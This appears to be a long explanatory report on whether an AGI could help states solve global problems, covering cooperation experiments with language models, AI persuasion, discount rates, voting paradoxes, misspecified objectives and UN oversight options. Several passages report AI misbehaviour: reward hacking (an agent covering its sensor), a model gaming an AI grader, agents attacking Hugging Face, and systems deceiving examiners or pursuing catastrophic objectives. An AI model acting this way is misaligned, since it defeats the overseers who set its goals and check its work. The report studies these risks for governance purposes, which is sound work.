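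In the second study, published in 2025, an AI handed out money from a shared pool, and players decided how much to pay back. If too many kept their money, the pool ran out. The AI learned to give generously when the pool was full. When the pool ran low, it gave less to people who had kept their money, but later included them again. Its rule produced more money in total and divided it more equally than the other rules. The researchers then worked out a simpler rule that imitated the AI's and that they could explain to the players, who preferred it to the original.

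These studies are good evidence that AI can discover rules that seem fair and that people had not thought of. They are weaker evidence about sovereign states, because the players could not leave the game or reject the result of a vote they lost. The rule also controlled the money. An international health fund could do the same by withholding grants from governments that misuse them, but nobody can exclude a country that keeps burning coal from the benefits of a stable climate.

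### Why cleverer agents may not cooperate more

Governments may eventually let AI agents negotiate on their behalf. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models share a resource. In each run, five copies of the same model caught fish from a simulated lake, where the stock doubled every month up to a limit. Most of the 15 models tested emptied the lake. The most capable models did best, but even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did worse when they could not talk to one another.

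More reasoning can make AI models less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025) gave OpenAI models 100 points, which they could keep or put into a pool that doubled and was then shared equally among four players. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, but o1, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 20 per cent of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) also found that o1-series models cooperated poorly in a repeated game in which players could pay to punish free-riders, while some simpler models cooperated well.

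These results are compatible. A selfish fisherman wants the lake to last, so foresight helps preserve it. In the points game, a player who puts in 100 points gets only 50 back, so a model that works this out has a selfish reason to keep its points. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. A model that plays for itself is also a poor substitute for a state's negotiator, who has to follow a government's instructions.

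Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that making an AI more capable will not by itself make it cooperative. They call an AI "solipsistic" if its developers train it as if the world would not react to it. Developers train on fixed data and test on fixed questions, but once the system is in use, people, institutions and other AIs adapt to it. The more it exploits a pattern in their past behaviour, the more reason they have to change, so the pattern disappears.

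Under the Kyoto Protocol, some Russian chemical plants could earn carbon credits by destroying waste gases. Schneider and Kollmuss reported in 2015 that the plants then produced more of the gases so they could earn credits for destroying them. An AI that designed such a scheme from the plants' past records would have underestimated how much waste gas they would produce.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence could predict these reactions, because it would have no data on a world that already contained it, people may change course once they learn of a prediction, and there are too many possible combinations of reactions to model. They add that even correct predictions would not give an AI the right to impose an outcome on people who had no chance to contest it.

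They argue persuasively that intelligence alone doesn't solve collective problems, but their argument is weaker as a forecast about treaties. They note that cooperation can evolve when the same identifiable partners meet repeatedly and can punish cheats. They think AI systems often lack these conditions, but states largely have them. More cooperation also isn't always better. In studies they cite, AI pricing agents learned to keep prices high together at their customers' expense. These findings don't rule out AI tools for making deals, but they suggest testing the tools with negotiators who can adapt and try to cheat, and giving governments the chance to reject what the tools propose.

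### Helping states agree and talking them into it

A mediator can get states to sign an agreement by finding better terms or by persuading them to accept bad ones. AI is becoming very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their topics, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. It was also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

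The AI's advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. Governments could impose similar limits on an AI mediator, require it to give its reasons in writing, and allow each side a few weeks to check them.

Trained diplomats would probably be harder to persuade than the people in these experiments, because they have instructions and colleagues who check their work. Voters and members of parliament have less protection, and many treaties need their approval. A government that wanted a treaty could use a persuasive AI to win over another country's public instead of improving the terms. An agreement won this way would also be fragile. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, each time after a change of president, and a new government would have good reason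 to leave a treaty that was against its country's interests.

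## What the system would be told to optimise

Even if governments kept every treaty, they would have to tell an AGI what to aim for. "Solve climate change, poverty and disease" is too vague, because the three goals compete for the same money. A billion dollars could vaccinate children this year, give cash to poor families or build sea walls for people born in 2080. To choose, a system needs weights for a life now against a life later, a poor family's dollar against a rich family's, and health against income. The ministry that divided $100 million between vaccination and bed nets did not need these weights, because both programmes prevented deaths.

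### Lives now and lives later

Economists use a discount rate, which works like compound interest in reverse, to compare benefits at different dates. At a yearly rate r, damage D that occurs in t years counts today as D ÷ (1 + r)^t. For example, $1,000 billion of climate damage a century from now counts as about $249 billion today at 1.4 per cent a year, and as about $15 billion at 4.3 per cent. An AGI that used the higher rate would not spend even $16 billion now to prevent that damage.

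The lower rate is the average in the *Stern Review*, Nicholas Stern's 2006 study of climate costs. 1Cademy's *Comparison of Policy Implications*, a teaching text, attributes the higher one to William Nordhaus, who later proposed the climate club. The carbon prices they recommended for 2015 were just as far apart, at $360 a ton for Stern and $35 for Nordhaus. A cement works that could capture its carbon dioxide for $100 a ton should do so at Stern's price but not at Nordhaus's.

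An article on the review, *Comparing Time Present with Time Future*, sets out the usual formula for the rate. Leaving aside a term for risk, it is

r = δ + η × g

Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which a benefit loses value merely because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent and η at 1, and expected growth of about 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus's 2007 model set δ at 1.5 per cent and η at 2, so growth of 1.4 per cent would give a rate of 4.3 per cent. Growth in his model slows over time, which lowers the discount rate, so 4.3 per cent is best treated as a rough average.

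Stern thought the only good reason to count future people for less was the chance that humanity would die out first. With his δ, harm to someone a century from now keeps about 90 per cent of its weight, compared with 23 per cent under Nordhaus's. Nordhaus chose his numbers to match the returns people actually earn on investments, since investments that earn more than climate spending could leave future generations better off.

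Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, object that Stern ignored "agent-relative" ethics, the view that people may care more about those close to them. This view would permit discounting later generations, and many parents would agree with it. But it would also permit each state to put its own citizens first, which would be awkward for a body answerable to many states.

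The economist Partha Dasgupta calculated that, with a 4 per cent return on investment, Stern's numbers would require people to save 97.5 per cent of national income, as the Cato Institute (2006), a libertarian think tank, reported. In the simplest model with η at 1, people should consume only 0.1 per cent of their wealth each year and reinvest the rest of the 4 per cent it earns. That saving rate is absurd, but the model leaves out technical progress. If later generations will be richer anyway, people today have much less reason to save for them.

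A better climate model could improve the estimate of $1,000 billion, but no amount of climate data would reveal the right value of δ.

### Weighting income and health

The same η can weight income by need. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth 50 times as much to a family living on $1,000 a year as to one living on $50,000. If η is 2, it is worth 2,500 times as much. Suppose an AGI can bring either $60 million to families on $50,000 or $2 million to families on $1,000. It should choose the first if every dollar counts equally, but the second if η is 1, because $2 million would then do as much good for the poorer families as $100 million would for the richer ones.

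Few governments apply η consistently. A government that used an η of 2 to justify spending less on future generations, because they will be richer, would by the same logic have to send very large sums to poor people abroad. An AGI that applied a single value everywhere would force governments to either spend more on future generations or send much more money abroad.

Health agencies often measure disease in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. Researchers add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness, multiplied by a weight between 0 for full health and 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose one programme would prevent the deaths of 100 young children with 80 years ahead of them, and another would spare 1,000 adults 20 years of blindness. The first averts 8,000 DALYs, and the second averts 12,000 if the weight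 for blindness is 0.6, roughly the figure the Global Burden of Disease study used for many years. For its 2010 edition, the study's researchers asked members of the public to compare pairs of conditions, and the weight fell to about 0.2. At that weight, the second programme averts only 4,000 DALYs. An AGI told to avert as many DALYs as possible would have switched from the adults to the children, even though blindness was no easier to live with than before.

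The system would also need to be told how much income a year of healthy life is worth. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, supported a survey of poor households in Ghana and Kenya, published in 2019. Respondents valued saving lives more highly, relative to raising incomes, than GiveWell had assumed. This suggests that the people a programme serves should help decide how it weighs health against income, but states would still have to combine the answers from different places.

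### Three countries that vote in a circle

Suppose three countries decide by majority vote which problem the AGI should tackle first.

| Country | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Climate | Poverty | Disease |
| B | Poverty | Disease | Climate |
| C | Disease | Climate | Poverty |

Climate beats poverty, poverty beats disease, and disease beats climate, each by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whoever sets the order of votes can choose the winner. If the countries first vote between poverty and disease, poverty wins and then loses to climate, but if they start with climate and poverty, disease wins in the end.

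Kenneth Arrow, an economist, showed in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. In its usual modern form, his theorem concerns any rule that turns the rankings of two or more voters, over three or more options, into one collective ranking. The collective ranking must be complete and free of circles. No rule can always produce one and also meet four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
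- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on any third option.
- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Even a more intelligent system could not satisfy conditions that have been proved incompatible, so governments would have to relax one of them. Their preferences may be less varied than the first condition allows. If the options can be placed on a single scale, such as the level of a carbon price, and each country prefers options closer to its favourite, the middle country's favourite would win a majority vote against any alternative. But the options in a choice between climate, poverty and disease cannot be placed on a single scale.

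Countries could also vote by points, for example giving 2 to their first choice and 1 to their second. If three countries rank climate, disease, poverty and two rank disease, poverty, climate, then disease wins with 7 points to climate's 6. If poverty is removed from the list, climate beats disease by three votes to two. This method always produces a result, but a delegation can change that result by adding or removing an option that nobody puts first, which breaks the third condition.

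Countries could also report how strongly they hold each preference, which rankings leave out, but each government would have a reason to exaggerate. An AGI might estimate this strength from what people do, but it would need a common scale for comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, lists this comparison among the unsolved problems of AI design in *If We Succeed* (2022). Finally, countries could accept an incomplete ranking and settle the rest by rotation or by lot. That is probably fair enough for choosing which problem comes first, but worrying for deciding the world's temperature.

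### Measures that become targets

Once governments agree on weights, they need a measure of success. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". For example, from 2000 Gavi offered poor countries' governments $20 for each additional child they reported vaccinating with a standard combined vaccine. Stephen Lim and colleagues later compared the reports with household surveys. Governments had reported about 14 million additional children, but the surveys pointed to about 7 million.

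An AGI could cause harm by pursuing an objective that omits something people care about, even if it falsified nothing. In an interview with the journalist Fortson, Russell imagines asking an AI to cure cancer. It reads the medical literature and proposes millions of untested compounds within hours. Within weeks, it has given every living person several tumours, because that is the fastest way to test the compounds. In his other example, people ask an AI to make the oceans less acidic. It invents a catalyst that does so quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate.

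The second example is exaggerated, since if the air lost a quarter of its oxygen, people at sea level would still have about as much as people in Bogotá have now. People in Bogotá would be in serious trouble, though, and real proposals for the oceans also have side effects. According to Naked Capitalism's *Climate Engineering Would Alter the Oceans, Reshaping Marine Life* (2026), powdered rock could make seawater less acidic, but fertilising algae to capture carbon could deplete the oxygen in the waters below and disrupt fisheries. A system that counted only captured carbon would ignore the harm to fisheries.

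*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives mathematical conditions under which leaving anything out of an objective can cause arbitrarily large harm. For example, if a health system with a fixed budget pays for malaria treatment, maternity care and mental health care, but its objective counts only the first two, an optimiser gains by moving every dollar out of mental health care. A less thorough manager might leave that funding alone, so a more capable system can do more damage with the same flawed objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which virtually any objective that rewards outcomes leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe, and concludes that safety under those conditions requires limiting the system's capabilities.

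### How much it helps to understand intent

Current language models largely understand that someone who asks for a cancer cure does not want everyone to get cancer. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad reports putting Russell's case to GPT-4o, which was already old by then. It suggested sensible research and refused to infect people, because the purpose of a cure was to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad thinks Russell's danger is plausible mainly for systems that receive their goals as simple formulas. He also discusses cases in which software has exploited such formulas, though these were very simple systems. One agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so that it could not see them.

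Thorstad's test is a fair reply to the literal version of Russell's story, but it is a single conversation in which the model had nothing to gain and no means of infecting anyone. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the standard counterargument that a system may know what people want and still pursue the objective that training gave it. The commentator thezvi's complaint that OpenAI's November model was good at pleasing an AI grader describes a mild form of this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes failures of specification, learning and execution. A good grasp of intent helps most with specification, because the system can fill in what its instructions omit. It helps less if the system has learned the wrong goal or carries out the right one badly.

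Russell proposes that the machine treat its objective as uncertain and learn what people want from their behaviour. Suppose the machine estimates that a plan has an 80 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20 per cent chance of doing 20 units of harm. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 4. If it first asks people who can recognise and veto a harmful plan, the expected value is 8. It therefore has a reason to ask, and to let people switch it off. That reason weakens if people judge badly. If they vetoed more than half of the good plans, going ahead without asking would have the higher expected value.

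Telling an AGI to do what its supervisors intend assumes that they share an intention. A cancer patient and her doctor want much the same thing, but the governments supervising an AGI may not agree on how much weight to give to effects in 2126 or how to value a year of healthy life. Even a system that understood each government perfectly would still have to choose between their views.

### The temperature that states would choose

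Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with tiny particles that aircraft release about 20 kilometres up. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo similarly cooled the world by about half a degree the following year. Aircraft could probably copy the effect for a few billion dollars a year at first. The method does not remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic.

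A hot country may want more cooling than a cold one that gains farmland and ice-free ports from warming. Suppose three countries prefer 0.5°C, 1°C and 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, and each suffers damage equal to the square of the difference between actual warming and its preferred level. In that order, they have 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the three countries' combined population, and 10, 30 and 60 per cent of their combined income. An AGI that knew all this exactly could recommend any of the following.

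| Rule | Warming chosen (°C) |
|---|---|
| Least total damage, with countries weighted by population | 0.80 |
| Majority vote | 1.00 |
| Least total damage, with countries weighted equally | 1.17 |
| Least damage to the worst-hit country | 1.25 |
| Least total damage, with countries weighted by income | 1.55 |

Without a rule, the country that wants the most cooling could act alone and impose 0.5°C, as players could in Ghidoni and colleagues' laboratory game.

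Real disagreements may be narrower. In 2019 Peter Irvine and colleagues simulated enough geoengineering to halve the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In less than 0.4 per cent of the ice-free land area, water supply and extreme rainfall moved further from their original levels than they did without geoengineering. If that holds in reality, almost every country might accept modest cooling, and the hard choices would be about whether to cool further. But the simulation dimmed the sun evenly, which aircraft releasing reflective particles cannot do.

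Finer control could make agreement harder. If countries are choosing only a global temperature, the options lie along a line, so a majority vote gives a stable answer. Climate modellers have also simulated releasing particles at several latitudes, which let them adjust the temperature difference between the hemispheres and so shift where tropical rain falls. Countries would then be choosing several things at once, and there could again be no option that beats all the others in a majority vote. Compensation might help, but the amount would depend on which climate each country had a right to.

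### Ways to set the objective

Hard limits are the most direct protection against plans like Russell's cancer trial. A rule against experimenting on people without their consent would forbid the trial, however many lives it might save. States already agree on some such limits. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) notes that international law bans slavery, torture and genocide whether or not a state has signed a treaty against them.

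Limits can leave loopholes. Wells reports that Russell, on BBC radio, imagined an AI told to solve climate change. It decides to get rid of people because they produce the carbon dioxide. When its designers forbid that, it persuades everyone to have fewer children until nobody is left. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains why a complete list of prohibitions is not feasible. The number of cases to spell out can grow exponentially. With only 20 yes-or-no features, a plan already has more than a million possible combinations. Limits can also forbid too much. A ban on exposing anyone to any risk without consent would rule out most power stations as well as geoengineering.

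Minimum thresholds let states protect several goals without agreeing exactly how to trade them off. They could instruct the system to keep warming below 2°C, bring everyone above the poverty line and vaccinate nine children in ten, and only then to maximise something else. This would stop it from sacrificing one goal entirely to the others. But if the three minimums cost $50 billion, $40 billion and $30 billion and the fund has $100 billion, the states need a rule for which minimum to relax, so they must again agree on how to weigh the goals.

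The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a moral parliament in 2009 as a way to act when nobody is sure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to how likely it seems, and the delegates bargain. Delegates who care most about future generations might give way on this year's health budget in return for a veto over policies that risk extinction. An AGI could simulate such bargaining well, and even theories with few delegates would get something. But somebody has to allocate the seats, and governments would presumably favour whichever theories suited their interests.

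Citizens' assemblies put such questions to ordinary people who have time to learn about them. NICE, the British body that decides which treatments the health service should fund, created a council of 30 members of the public in 2002. When NICE asked about age, the council advised against valuing health more highly in one age group than in another. An AGI would need this kind of weighting. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, discussed the climate, so the method can be used across borders, though 100 people are a small sample of eight billion. If the AGI also briefed the members, it could steer them. Russell warns that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

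States could also revise the objective every few years, as they do with their targets under the Paris Agreement. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* shows that letting people update an incomplete objective as the system works can avoid much of the loss it would otherwise cause. Revision works well for bed nets, because states can correct a bad choice the following year. It works less well for geoengineering, because if states suddenly stopped a large programme, most of the warming it had masked would return within a decade or two.

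Hard limits, thresholds and regular revision look like the most practical combination, because governments can agree on what they will not tolerate without first agreeing on a moral theory. Assemblies could advise on the remaining weights. None of these methods settles who has the right to make the final choice.

### Sharing the gains from superintelligence

Bostrom and colleagues avoid choosing between moral theories. They call their method a "vector field" because it gives a direction in which superintelligence should shift policy from many different starting points, rather than a single destination. A socialist and a libertarian want different amounts of redistribution, but both might have reason to want more of it in a world with superintelligence than they do now. The paper derives three criteria for sharing the gains from superintelligence.

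Universal benefit means that everyone exposed to the risks of superintelligence gets a share of the gains. The paper's example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but could still die if it goes wrong. Fairness therefore requires compensating her with a share that reflects the risk she bore. An AGI project that benefited only its member states would fail this test.

Epsilon-magnanimity, named after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity, means meeting claims that cost a tiny fraction of total resources and that few people oppose for reasons other than cost. If the world economy grew to about 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of it would give every person $40,000 a year. The paper argues that, at that level of wealth, it matters more that a rich state gives something than whether it gives 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

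Wealth alone may not bring this about. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that nearly ending extreme poverty would take only a tiny share of today's world output, yet governments are not paying it. This is a good reason to write a guaranteed minimum into the objective before anyone gets rich. Another, from Bostrom and colleagues, is that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, so most states would gain from agreeing in advance to share its proceeds, much as people gain from buying insurance.

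Continuity means avoiding needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power, whether through concentration, where a few end up with nearly everything, or "permutation", where people's future position bears little relation to their present one. It appeals to governments that expect to lose from such changes. It offers less to the poorest, who might gain from a reshuffle, although the paper notes that people who want to help the poor usually prefer reducing inequality to having a few of the poor swap places with the rich.

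These criteria work best for things that more wealth can increase, such as income and medicine. They help little in choosing a global temperature, because three countries can't each have a different one, however rich they become.

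## The United Nations as supervisor

If states set limits for an AGI and wanted to revise them every few years, they would need a forum for voting and inspectors to check that the system complied. The United Nations is the obvious candidate, since 193 states already belong to it. But so far UN bodies only study and discuss advanced AI, and none inspects frontier systems.

### What the UN can do now

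In 2025 the General Assembly, in which each member state has one vote, created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts review evidence about AI, much as the UN's climate panel reviews evidence about global warming. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In July the panel warned of harm to users' mental health, destructive uses of AI and the difficulty of controlling it, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

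UN DESA's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance* explains that the panel reports each year to the Global Dialogue, where governments, companies and scientists exchange advice. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that 111 of the countries attending had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

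The panel depends on companies' goodwill for much of its most important evidence, because nobody outside an AI laboratory can test an unreleased model unless the laboratory agrees. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, could only encourage experts from the laboratories to engage with the panel, as Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported.

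The Security Council has more power because its fifteen members can make decisions that bind every UN member. It held sessions on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed it on the technology's dangers in September 2026, the Associated Press reported. Such a briefing does not oblige anyone to act.

On 23 November Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. They called on governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models and reports of serious incidents. The framework is meant to help countries build their own safety systems, which many lack. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. He said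 before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

The hosts also want a fund to help countries build their own AI capacity. They are seeking initial pledges of about $3 billion, but their declaration names no donors, as the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung noted. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed that countries in the same region share pools of AI chips. Three billion dollars would pay for less than a tenth of a one-gigawatt data centre, but it could buy a lot of testing, which takes far less compute than training a frontier model.

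### Proposals for an international agency

The September call for an international institution came from Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway. It also asks companies to accept mandatory tests before releasing a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at first, and by the Bridgetown summit 32 states had joined. The original list on the Finnish president's website includes none of the Security Council's five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France.

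Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the call does not define the capability thresholds at which the institution would bring states together, or propose penalties for a state that ignores it. Whether the institution would be part of the UN is also undecided. Stubb would prefer that it were but does not want states to reject it for that reason alone, while Støre hopes the G7 and G20 will take up the idea, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

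The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier expert group appointed by Guterres, considered an agency and decided not to recommend one yet. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), said that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, and that states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It listed developments that might change this: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can contain, systems that nobody can trace to an owner, or signs of superintelligence. Stubb and Støre cited an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by autonomous agents, which OpenAI later concluded were probably its own. The attack arguably comes close to the first of these developments, although OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it found out.

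The advisory body also said that an agency could set safety standards, monitor systems that threaten international peace or human rights, investigate incidents and check that states keep their obligations. The report warned that states may respond too late if they wait until a threat is obvious.

The panel that Jerome Glenn chairs for former presidents of the General Assembly was less cautious. Its nine members include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Glenn's *AGI Governance and the United Nations* summarises the panel's 2025 report. The report proposes the certification system and the study of a UN agency that Glenn advocates. A certificate would confirm that an AGI is secure, aligned with human values and not deceptive. The report also proposes an observatory to track research towards AGI and warn governments early, and a framework convention to set shared objectives,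 with more specific protocols to follow. Glenn wants the Assembly to hold a meeting on AGI and parliaments to begin work on national licensing, and he wants all of this done within three years.

| Body or proposal | Who would decide | What it could examine | How it could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel (already exists) | 40 experts | Published research and anything laboratories volunteer | It has no means |
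| Bridgetown framework | Each government | Advanced models, through independent evaluators | National law |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | UN members, in a way still to be agreed | Whatever they agree to verify | Meetings of states when a model crosses a threshold |
| Advisory body's possible agency | UN members | Dangerous systems, incidents and states' compliance | Enforcement powers, left undefined |
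| Glenn's panel | The Assembly at first, then the convention's members | An AGI's security, development and behaviour | Refusal of a certificate |

A certificate would be only as good as the tests behind it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a very capable system isn't deceiving its examiners. Governments could agree the convention quickly or slowly. They agreed a framework treaty on the ozone layer in 1985 and added the Montreal Protocol two years later. They agreed a framework treaty on climate in 1992, but took five years to agree the Kyoto Protocol and another eight to bring it into force, without the United States.

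### How far the nuclear model fits

States that sign a full safeguards agreement with the IAEA declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check the declarations. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology. The advisory body counts 182 states with such agreements. If a state cheats, the agency can report it to the Security Council, but inspectors cannot stop a determined government. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

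The advisory body thinks AI is harder to supervise than nuclear technology because AI has countless uses and private companies build most of it, whereas nuclear technology depends on specific materials that states largely control. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, also said in July that an "IAEA for AI" would be difficult because model development is diffuse, according to Legit.ng's *UN secretary-general race*.

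Grossi's objection applies more to AI in general than to the largest training runs. A company that trains a model on 100,000 processors needs a huge building, a great deal of electricity and chips that only a few suppliers make, so inspectors could probably find the site. Supervision is harder after training, because anyone who steals the model's weights can copy them, which is impossible with uranium.

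Aviation and banking offer a form of enforcement that does not need the Security Council. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards, and countries can refuse to let airlines land if the airlines do not meet them. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks and investors wary of those countries. Pakistan spent four years on one of these lists and tightened its laws to get off it.

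States could treat AI in the same way by refusing to buy models that had not passed an agreed test. This would hurt a company with customers abroad but would do little to stop a government building an AGI for its own use.

### Three legal routes

The UN General Assembly can set up subsidiary organs under Article 22 of the UN Charter, as it did with the children's fund UNICEF, and no state can veto the decision. The Assembly could therefore create an office that tests models with their owners' consent, or one that runs an AI adviser for health ministries that want it. But except on internal UN matters such as the budget, the Assembly can only recommend action to states, so it could not force a company in California or Hangzhou to admit inspectors.

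The Security Council can also create organs and require states to cooperate with them. After the 1991 Gulf War, it set up a commission whose inspectors searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and destroyed large stocks of them. Iraq had just lost the war and had no veto, but the United States and China, where companies develop most frontier models, could each veto a similar commission for AI.

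A separate treaty is the usual way to create an inspectorate. The IAEA has its own statute, budget and governing board, although it reports to the UN. A treaty for AI could drop the veto and give inspectors detailed powers, but it would bind only states that joined. Its drafters would have to decide whether it could take effect without the United States and China. Requiring both to join would let either one block the treaty by not joining, but a treaty without them might cover almost none of the leading AI companies.

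The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the danger of the second choice. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and neither the United States nor China has done so. The treaty's organisation has nevertheless built a network of more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. An AI inspectorate could also start work before its treaty takes effect, but it would usually have to get evidence about a training run from the company or its host government, whereas monitoring stations can detect a bomb's seismic waves from other countries.

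The most ambitious route is to amend the UN Charter, for example to create a council for AGI with binding powers and no veto. Under Article 108, two-thirds of UN members (at least 129 of 193) must vote for an amendment in the General Assembly, and two-thirds must ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

Article 109 allows a conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one, so a permanent member cannot block it. But all five permanent members must ratify any changes it proposes. No such conference has ever met. States amended the Charter only in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly to add seats to the Security Council and the Economic and Social Council, and left the veto intact. Charter reform is a poor plan for an AGI that may arrive within a few years, because it needs the consent of the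 states whose power it would reduce.

### Running a programme with vetoes

The choice of the next Secretary-General shows how the veto works. Guterres leaves office on 31 December. A candidate for his job needs at least nine votes in the Security Council and no veto, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). In the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, eleven members supported Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, but two permanent members opposed her. Eight members supported Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, and one permanent member opposed her.

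Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears* reported that the Security Council had not chosen a candidate by 4 December, so the UN had no incoming leader with a position on AI. Guterres plans to advise his successor to pay special attention to control of AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Three permanent members opposed Grossi, the candidate with the most relevant experience. Nusseibeh entered the race months after the July debate in which other candidates discussed AI, but her government was among the first to sign the Finnish and Norwegian call.

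Delay could be more dangerous in supervising an AGI than in choosing an official. If each of the Security Council's five permanent members independently blocked one decision in ten, about 41 per cent of decisions would fail (1 − 0.9⁵). If an AGI can run until the Council votes to stop it, a permanent member that profits from the system can veto the shutdown. Any permanent member can shut it down, however, if its permission expires every six months and the Council must vote to renew it.

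Requiring regular renewal is safer for an experimental system, but harder on people who depend on it. In 2014 the Security Council authorised the UN to send aid into rebel-held Syria through four border crossings without the government's consent. The authorisation had to be renewed regularly, and Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, used its veto to reduce the number of crossings. Only one remained by July 2020, although millions of people still needed food and medicine. A malaria programme that depended on an AGI to allocate drugs would be vulnerable to the same use of the veto.

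The Assembly can sometimes work around the Council. In 1950, when the Soviet Union refused to give Secretary-General Trygve Lie a second term, the Assembly extended his term by three years on its own. That worked because the job was within the UN, but the Assembly could not switch off a data centre in Texas if the American government wanted to keep it on.

### One state, one vote, and one budget

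If the General Assembly ran the programme itself, no state would have a veto, but each would have one vote regardless of population, which many people would find strange. Nigeria, where about three in ten of the world's malaria deaths occur, would have the same vote as Malta. The 129 least populous states, with about 8 per cent of the world's people, could form a two-thirds majority.

Poor countries would probably do well under this system. The Group of 77, an alliance of developing countries, has 134 members, which is enough for a two-thirds majority if they vote together. They could direct an AGI towards malaria even if every rich country preferred to spend the money on cancer. But the rich countries could stop paying. The United States and China are charged 22 and 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget, and the UN has little power to make them pay on time. Most of its aid agencies depend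 on voluntary contributions, which donors often reserve for projects they choose.

The UN could not build an AGI from its own funds. Its regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion, and a one-gigawatt data centre would cost roughly $40 billion, more than eleven times that. The wider UN system spends far more, but most of that money goes to food, refugees, health and other commitments, and donors are cutting their contributions. Even with enough money, the UN would need chips and engineers that companies already have.

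Inspecting AI systems would cost much less than building them. The IAEA runs its nuclear inspections and all its other regular work on a little over €400 million a year. An AI inspectorate with that budget could pay for a few hundred specialists and a good deal of testing, though it would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. The UN's existing budget is therefore too small to build and operate an AGI, but lack of money does not rule out checking systems built by others.

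### Where governments stand

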